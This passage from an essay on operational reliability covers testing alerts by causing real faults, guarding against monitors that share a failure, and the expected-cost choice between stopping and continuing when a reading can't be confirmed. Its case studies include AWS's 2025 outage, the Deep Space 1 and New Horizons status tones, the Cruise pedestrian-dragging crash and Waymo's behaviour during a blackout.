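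Breaking a system on purpose to test its monitor has to imitate the real failure closely. Another of Wu's alerts, which was supposed to report that no language model was available, searched a log for a phrase that the monitored program had never written. The alert passed its own test because the test put that phrase in the log. Cutting off the models for a minute would have exposed the mistake.

FirstEnergy's restart had a similar weakness. At 15:08, the start-up checks confirmed that the expected processes were running, but nobody sent a test alarm. NERC concluded that a full test could have revealed the failure then, 34 minutes before the computer staff learned of it.

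A test of this kind can follow these steps, on a spare copy of the system if the fault could do harm:

1. Write down the fault that the check should detect and how quickly a person should hear about it.
2. Cause that fault in the system itself.
3. Wait for the message to reach the phone of the person on duty, and record the time.
4. Switch off the check and cause the fault again. If the alert still arrives, something else raised it.
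5. Restore everything, and confirm that the check is on and the alert has cleared.

Wu uses the fourth step to find checks that have no effect. The automated reader missed each of the six known errors when the relevant rule was switched off, so every rule the test relied on helped catch at least one error.

An operator with hundreds of checks can start by testing a random sample. In Wu's system, 67 of the 827 checks, or about 8%, were empty at the end of the study. At that rate, testing 35 checks at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that is empty. All 67 had the same cause, so a single failure is a reason to look for others with that cause. Each critical check needs its own test, and another after a restart or any change to the check, the system or the alarm path.

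Some organisations schedule these tests. Meta's monitoring systems each lose a whole region's capacity about once every 30 days, on a day that a program chooses. Engineers expect users not to notice. This tests whether the monitoring survives a planned loss of equipment, though an orderly shutdown is less severe than a sudden one.

### Who watches the last monitor

A monitor that watches another monitor can fail too. Allawala describes this problem at Airbnb, which runs a separate set of monitoring programs to watch its main ones. Instead of adding another full set, which would also need watching, Airbnb uses a permanent alert. Its monitoring programs keep sending the alert to Amazon's message service, and a CloudWatch alarm pages an engineer if the messages stop.

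The benefit of each extra monitor falls quickly if they share a weakness. Suppose each monitor is dead 1% of the time for reasons of its own, and a shared cause, such as a network failure, disables them all 0.1% of the time:

| Monitors | Chance that all are dead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.10% |

A second monitor removes nine-tenths of the risk, but a third removes almost none of what remains, so an operator who has two should put any further effort into separating them. Wu's automated reader and its watchdog ran on the same Mac, so when someone shut the Mac down, both stopped, and the reader lost a day of its live trial.

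Extra monitors can also do damage. Wu built an audit that corrected differences between the planned schedule and the real one, and its corrections caused three incidents. Wu then adopted a rule that an audit may observe the system but never change it.

The chain of monitors can reasonably end with a small one that runs elsewhere and has only one job, which is to call a person when the signal it expects stops arriving. Two organisations, or two sites of one organisation, can also monitor each other's permanent alerts, so that each is checked by the other. If both stop at once, nobody gets a call, so the operator should look for anything they share that could stop both.

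The final check is a scheduled manual test. Once a month, for example, someone can switch off the permanent alert without telling the engineer on duty and time how long the call takes to arrive. If the last monitor fails just after one test, the failure may stay hidden until the next, so the operator should base the interval on how long the system could safely run without working alarms.

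## Acting on a metric when no one can confirm it

Even a reliable alarm is useful only if the system responds to it. If a reading turns bad or disappears and nobody can confirm it in time, an unattended system can continue, try again, enter a safe state or call for help. A *safe state* is a condition that a system can enter by itself and in which further harm is unlikely, such as a lift stopped at the nearest floor with its doors open.

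It makes sense for a system to keep working after a check fails if the work doesn't depend on that check. In the outage of October 2025, the AWS program that manages physical servers lost contact with them because its checks relied on the failed DynamoDB database. Customers' machines that were already running continued to run normally. The program only stopped placing new machines on the servers it had lost contact with.

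Retrying works for brief faults, but it can overload a system that is recovering. When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the same program tried to re-establish contact with every server in the region. With so many servers to contact, attempts expired before they finished, and the program queued more to replace them. It made no progress until engineers limited its incoming work at 4:14 and restarted some of its machines. By 5:28 it had regained contact with all the servers.

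Calling for help works only if someone can answer before the harm occurs.

### How sure to be before stopping

Stopping a healthy system wastes time or money, and letting a faulty one run does damage. Let *F* be the cost of stopping unnecessarily, *M* the extra damage if a faulty system keeps running, and *p* the chance that it is faulty. Continuing then costs *pM* on average and stopping costs (1 − *p*)*F*, so stopping is better when

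$$p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If an unnecessary stop costs \$1,000 and an unstopped fault costs \$50,000, the system should stop whenever the chance of a fault is above about 2%. The table applies this threshold to the heartbeat and outcome check from the earlier calculation.

| Reading | Chance of a fault | Average cost of continuing | Average cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat stops | 91% | \$45,700 | \$90 |
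| Heartbeat continues | 4.0% | \$2,020 | \$960 |
| Outcome check passes | 0.26% | \$130 | \$1,000 |

A normal heartbeat isn't enough to justify running this system unattended, because stopping still has a lower expected loss than continuing. The system needs a better check first.

The right threshold can change during a job, because the cost of stopping depends on what the system is doing at the time.

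### Deep Space 1's four tones

Spacecraft engineers have long had to make these decisions in advance, since a distant craft may be out of contact for days. NASA's Deep Space 1, launched in October 1998, tested a way for a craft to report its health with almost no data. Engineers usually download measurements from a spacecraft daily or several times a week, and most of the time they find nothing wrong. On Deep Space 1, software on board compared the measurements with limits and selected one of four radio tones. Sherwood, Wyatt and colleagues, in *Lessons Learned During Implementation and Early Operations*, define the tones and the meaning of silence:

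| Signal | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Everything is working as expected | No need to download engineering data |
| Interesting | Make contact when convenient | A device reset itself to clear an error |
| Important | Make contact within a certain time, or the craft could deteriorate or lose data | Memory is nearly full |
| Urgent | The craft can't recover without help | The ion engine's swivel mount is stuck |
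| No tone | The tone system is off, the antenna isn't pointing at Earth, or a fault prevented transmission | |

JPL's *Beacon Monitor Operations* suggests a month and a week as possible deadlines for the middle two tones.

Later in its mission, Deep Space 1 was due to send full data only once a week. If a fault shut down its ion engine just after one of these sessions, nobody would know for up to a week, and the craft could go only a few weeks without thrust and still reach its target asteroid. A tone sent between sessions would reveal the problem sooner.

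The craft sent its tone at scheduled times, usually for about half an hour, because continuous transmission would have taken power from the engine. Silence at a scheduled time could therefore be a sign of failure, but wasn't always. Sherwood and colleagues point out that a craft might put off reporting that it's fine while it does more important work, but not indefinitely. They recommend judging silence by the time since the last tone and the history of earlier ones.

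Under one proposal, a space telescope would transmit a tone only when it needed help. Silence could then mean either that the telescope was healthy or that it was too damaged to transmit. A regular "nominal" tone avoids this ambiguity, as does an alert that always fires.

### How the limits chose the tone

The software first worked out what the craft was doing, such as cruising, thrusting or turning. It then compared 76 measurements with the limits for that activity, because a temperature that is normal during a turn might indicate a fault during cruise. A value outside its limits could trigger the "interesting" or "important" tone. The "urgent" tone meant that the craft's separate fault-protection software couldn't fix a problem and had put the craft into standby.

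*Beacon Monitor Operations Experiment* (DeCoste, Finley and colleagues) reports that the limits caused many false alarms. The team first set them just outside the highest and lowest values recorded since launch. Several measurements immediately went out of range because the limits were in physical units and much of the data was in raw sensor counts. After the team corrected this, some sensors that could only read from 0 to 255 showed negative values because another program was treating every count above 127 as negative. A reading of 200, for example, became −56.

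Correct readings caused false alarms too. Temperatures fell as the craft moved away from the Sun. The onboard software sampled once a second, so it recorded brief peaks that the data sent to Earth usually missed. Turning the craft to photograph targets for navigation also pushed sensor readings outside their cruise range, until the team extended the limits for manoeuvres to cover these turns.

The engineers recorded several lessons:

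- People who know each part of the craft should choose its measurements and limits. When asked, they often gave one set of limits for every activity, which had to be wide enough for the most extreme one and could therefore hide a fault.
- The tone software should be part of the fault-protection software. Deep Space 1's designers had separated the two, and the tone software could only compare single values with limits, while fault protection could weigh several together.
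- The whole system needs testing before launch on hardware like the real craft's. The team had tested the tone software only for interference with other programs, and problems found after launch delayed its use.

The experiment is much better evidence that a distant craft can send a tone than that it can choose the right one. Ground equipment identified the tones in most tests, including some where the engineer didn't know which to expect. But the flight team didn't rely on the software to judge the craft's condition and never enabled the link between standby and the "urgent" tone.

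### A green report every week for 321 days

New Horizons, which flew past Pluto in 2015, was the first mission to use hibernation and status tones in routine operation, according to Spaceflight Now. Its longest hibernation began on 7 August 2025 and lasted 321 days. On 23 June 2026, controllers confirmed that it had woken safely. The confirmation took almost nine hours to reach Earth from 5.9 billion miles away. NASA (2026) reports that every weekly status report during the hibernation was "green".

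A green tone carries very little information, but there were good reasons to trust this one. Few things could go wrong while the craft hibernated. Stern (2017) explains in *The PI's Perspective* that the radios, main computer, power distribution, temperature control and three instruments stay on during hibernation, while most other systems, including guidance and propulsion, are off. The craft also stays in a stable spin (NASA, 2025). Conditions therefore changed slowly, and the limits didn't have to allow for the turns that caused false alarms on Deep Space 1.

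The tone was also due every week, so a missing one would have stood out. Stern describes seven possible tones, one green and the rest shades of red, and recalls a handful of reds in about 250 weeks of hibernation before Pluto. Bowman (2023), in *New Horizons Mission Operations and Encounter Planning*, counts six reds. At that rate, the chance of 46 green weeks in a row is about one in three, so the latest run is not unusual. The earlier reds are better evidence that the tone could change, because a tone stuck on green would never have produced them.

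Finally, the team could check the tones against fuller data. After the craft woke, the team's first task was to download its health and safety records, which could reveal a slow problem that had stayed within the limits. The team had also built up to long hibernations gradually. During the first hibernation, in 2007, it planned seven check-ins in two weeks.

Under the weekly schedule, the craft could still be silent for up to a week, plus the signal's travel time. This was acceptable because the craft could respond to many faults by itself. *The New Horizons Spacecraft* (Hersman, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes about 170 onboard rules for these responses, some of which put the craft into a safe mode that keeps it in contact with Earth.

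### When a safe mode would ruin the mission

One of those rules took effect on 4 July 2015, ten days before the Pluto flyby. The main computer was compressing stored data while saving the flyby commands, and the two jobs overloaded it. When the fault software could no longer detect the computer's heartbeat, it switched control to the backup computer and put the craft into safe mode. Controllers lost contact at 1:54 p.m. Eastern time and regained it at 3:11.

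The main computer was undamaged, and the team later switched back to it. But a round trip for a message took about nine hours, so nobody on Earth could have told the software to wait. Bowman reports that the recovery needed three round trips and that there was time for four before the nine-day flyby sequence had to start. The craft lost just under three days of planned activity, none of it among the most important observations.

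The same response during the flyby could have lost those observations for good. Near Pluto, the craft therefore ran in an *encounter mode* that prevented it from entering safe mode. Hersman and colleagues explain that the craft would try to fix any fault itself and then resume its observations. In the earlier formula, *F* had risen from a few days' work to the purpose of the mission, so stopping required stronger evidence.

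Encounter mode also had a time limit. If the command to leave it failed, the craft would go into safe mode when the limit expired. Before the closest part of the flyby, the team downloaded samples of the best data already collected, so that they would still have some data if they lost the craft.

### Limiting what one check can remove

The health checks for AWS's Network Load Balancer, which spreads requests across many servers, had no equivalent protection when they began to fail on working equipment. The earlier database outage had delayed network settings, which caused the false alarms.

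| 20 October 2025, Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:28 a.m. | A backlog of network settings starts going out to new servers |
| 5:30 a.m. | Some customers begin to get connection errors |
| 6:52 a.m. | Monitoring detects the problem |
| 7:04 a.m. | Failed checks cause automation to shut down servers that support Lambda, a service for running customers' code |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers switch off automatic failover, and working equipment returns to service |
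| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers switch failover back on |

Some of the automatic responses were much harder to reverse than others. Load-balancer equipment could return to service as soon as failover was off, but Lambda had to replace the servers it had lost while AWS was still having trouble starting new ones. Lambda didn't clear its backlog until 2:15 p.m. When a system can't confirm a reading and has a choice of actions, it should therefore try the one that is easier to reverse first.

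AWS plans to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger a failover. A simplified example shows the benefit. Ten servers share the traffic equally, and each can handle up to 15% of it. A check then reports that six have failed:

| Response | Requests that fail if six servers really failed | Requests that fail if all ten work |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all six | 40% | 40% |
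| Remove at most three | 43% | None |

The limit makes things slightly worse if the check is right, because three broken servers stay in use, but it prevents the whole outage if the check is wrong. The limit is less suitable when a broken server can corrupt data or send money to the wrong person, since these errors may do more harm than a failed request.

A fallback designed for missing readings may not cover wrong ones. AWS designed its Support Center to bypass an account-information system if that system's responses were unsuccessful. During an outage, the system returned invalid responses instead, so the bypass didn't start and the Support Center blocked legitimate customers from creating or viewing support cases for almost three hours.

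### A car that pulled over with a person underneath

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then began pulling over to the side of the road to reach what the industry calls a *minimal risk condition*, dragging her about 20 feet.

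Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructs the events from an inquiry that Cruise commissioned:

| Time after the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The software wrongly classifies the crash as a side impact |
| 1.78 seconds | The taxi comes to a stop |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect while it is still moving |
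| 5.8 seconds | The software detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to stop the taxi |
| 8.8 seconds | The taxi stops for good |

The pullover could have continued for up to 100 feet, but the software stopped it because a wheel was slipping, without detecting that someone was trapped. A side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout. According to Cruise, the taxi would have made an emergency stop instead of pulling over if the collision had been frontal. The taxi was also in the outermost lane already, but the software did not register this because of an error in its map.

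Remote contractors in Arizona seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco did not establish it until 3:45 the next morning, more than six hours after the crash.

Pulling over is often sensible after a minor collision, because a stopped car blocks traffic and other vehicles may hit it. But after a car hits a pedestrian, moving could drag the person. If that is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, then by the formula the car should stay still unless the chance that someone is underneath is below about 0.01%. This car had lost track of a pedestrian it had just hit, so it had no basis for putting the chance that low. Koopman argues that it should have waited for remote staff, and that after a crash a car should not move until the position of everyone nearby is clear.

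Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *PE23018 Close Resume* (2025), the company told the US road-safety regulator that with the update, the car "would have remained stationary". Cruise (2023) had estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles because of the fault. Several million miles without such a collision would therefore have been weak evidence that the pullover was safe.

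### When every car calls for help at once

NHTSA's *PE22014 Close Resume*, from a separate investigation of Cruise, warns that immobilised vehicles can also increase the risk of a crash. Waymo's driverless taxis had a different problem with stopping on 20 December 2025, when a large power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights.

According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it's safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and those waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service during the outage and later said it would give cars information about power failures so they could proceed more decisively.

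A single car waiting 30 seconds does little harm, so the cautious rule probably worked well on ordinary days. But one cause could trigger it in cars across the city. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and a power failure produces 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 400 cars are waiting, and the last will wait another 20 minutes even if no more requests arrive.

An operator should test a safe state with the whole fleet in it, and calculate how many help requests people can answer at once. Cars that can't get an answer need another response, such as moving to where they won't block the road if they can establish that nobody is in the way.

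### Writing the response down beforehand

For each important reading, the operator can decide in advance what a bad value should trigger, what a missing value should trigger, and how long the system may act alone. A program that pays benefits might have these rules:

| Reading | Automatic response | Call a person |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's records are unavailable | Mark the payment "unknown", don't send it again, and retry the lookup at longer and longer intervals | After an hour |
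| A fraud finding breaks an invariant | Stop all fraud findings and collections, but keep paying undisputed claims | Immediately |
| Half of all claims suddenly fail a check | Suspend actions that are hard to reverse, and test the check on claims with known answers | Immediately |
| The daily outcome check gives no result | Continue for one day, then stop making new fraud findings | After the first missed result |

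Switching off the whole program would be unsafe because some claimants need the money for rent, so the program should stop making accusations long before it stops payments.
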